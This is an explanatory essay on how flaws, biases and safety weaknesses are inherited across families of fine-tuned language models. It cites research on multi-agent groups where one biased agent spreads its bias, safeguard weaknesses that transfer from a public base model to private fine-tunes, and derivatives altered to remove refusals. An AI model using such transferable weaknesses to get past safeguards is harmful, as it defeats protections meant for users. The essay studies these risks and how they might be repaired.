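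Models with different ancestors can give independent first answers, but agents that talk to each other at length can lose that independence. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes groups whose members converged, overlooking the same security holes in code and developing more similar preferences when reviewing papers. In a hiring task, one biased agent passed its bias to the rest, and the bias remained after the researchers removed that agent. Groups of mixed models developed the same problems.

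A buyer can learn little from any of these committees about two companies' derivatives of one checkpoint, which fall somewhere between identical copies and separate models. A useful study would compare a committee of models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint with a committee of equally accurate but unrelated models.

### Weak points that survive fine-tuning

Safety flaws are the inherited errors that matter most, and researchers have tested directly whether fine-tuned models share them with their base models. *One Leak Away* (2025) found that weaknesses discovered in a pretrained model's safeguards carried over to its own fine-tuned versions significantly more often than weaknesses discovered in unrelated pretrained models did. Unlike most comparisons between judges, this one separates the effect of a shared base from what all language models have in common. The finding also means that a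 company can't hide inherited flaws by keeping its derivative private, because anyone can study the public base model.

Descendants probably share weaknesses because fine-tuning changes so little of the parent model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and leaves them in place underneath. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (2026) found that Foundation-Sec, a security model made from Llama-3.1-8B, classifies computer commands through much the same internal route as Llama's Instruct version. Fine-tuning had concentrated the work in fewer attention heads and tied the decision more closely to certain words, which created new weaknesses that ordinary tests of the model didn't reveal. A developer therefore has to test for both the parent's flaws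 and new ones.

Developers of models built on the same base also differ widely in how safe they want their models to be. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) selected test models for a safety patch from about 2,700 declared derivatives of four small bases, including Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B. The selection includes models for coding and for filtering harmful requests, as well as models that their developers had trained on harmful data or altered to remove refusals. It favours well-documented models, so it doesn't show how common each kind is.

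### One repair for many descendants

Descendants can inherit repairs as well as flaws. If hundreds of products descend from one checkpoint, all their makers can use a careful audit of that checkpoint to learn where to look for flaws, and none of them could afford such an audit alone. O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, go furthest. They filter the pretraining text so that the base model never learns the unwanted material and its descendants cannot inherit it.

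A repair made to a base model before release reaches every later descendant, but one made afterwards does not by itself reach the descendants that already exist. O'Brien and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report for the point that nobody can recall all the copies of a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Each developer would have to start again from the corrected base or transfer the correction to their own model. In principle, they could do this as in task arithmetic, by adding the difference between the old and corrected base weights to the derivative's weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* aims at something similar, a patch that developers can apply after fine-tuning without more training. Every developer would still have to hear of the repair and choose to apply it.

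Shared flaws matter more when many derivatives come from the same model family. In most months, at least two fifths of new derivatives are built on Qwen models, and Longpre and colleagues found that downloads began to concentrate again in 2025 after years of spreading across more models and developers. They stress that downloads don't measure deployment, so nobody knows how many working products a flaw in one Qwen checkpoint would reach.

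### Which traits spread within a family

Fine-tuning makes models differ from their parent, but often in the same direction. Laufer and colleagues compared related models on Hugging Face by their model card text and their tags for licence, language and task. Members of one family resembled each other more than random pairs did. But two siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent, which suggests the changes were not random.

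A parent model might, for example, list ten languages and have a restrictive licence. If two uploaders who don't know each other each make an English-only version with a permissive licence, both children differ from the parent in the same two ways but not from each other. Laufer and colleagues found such drifts across the site, towards English, permissive licences and shorter, more standardised model cards.

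Siblings resemble each other more than their parent in metadata, but this finding doesn't cover hidden states or wrong answers. The weights should show the opposite pattern, with siblings farther from each other than from their parent. The only internal result that resembles the metadata pattern comes from the cache experiment with Qwen3-8B, which lost less accuracy with its sibling's cache than with its parent's. Developers who want similar products may push their models towards similar behaviour, which could make siblings' mistakes more alike than ancestry alone would. Nobody has yet compared siblings' errors to test this.

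Some traits rarely arise through fine-tuning but persist once they exist. Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same Hugging Face data to trace vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Of 22,928 fine-tuned children of text models, only 50 (0.218 per cent) were vision-language models. Among fine-tuned vision-language models with a declared parent, 94.5 per cent had a parent that could already process images. In biology, a founder effect occurs when a few individuals start a new population and their traits dominate it. Here, the document-reading model donut-base was the parent in 28 per cent of the recorded parent-child links between vision-language models, and four Qwen models accounted for another 29 per cent.

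Cebrian's figures rest on tags, which leave out much of the ancestry. About 60 per cent of vision-language models have no recorded parent, yet many of them contain an existing text model with an image component attached. Such a model looks like the start of a new line in the records. Its text component may still have the errors and weaknesses of a Llama or Qwen checkpoint, and a developer using the family tree to find affected models would miss it, along with everything built on it.
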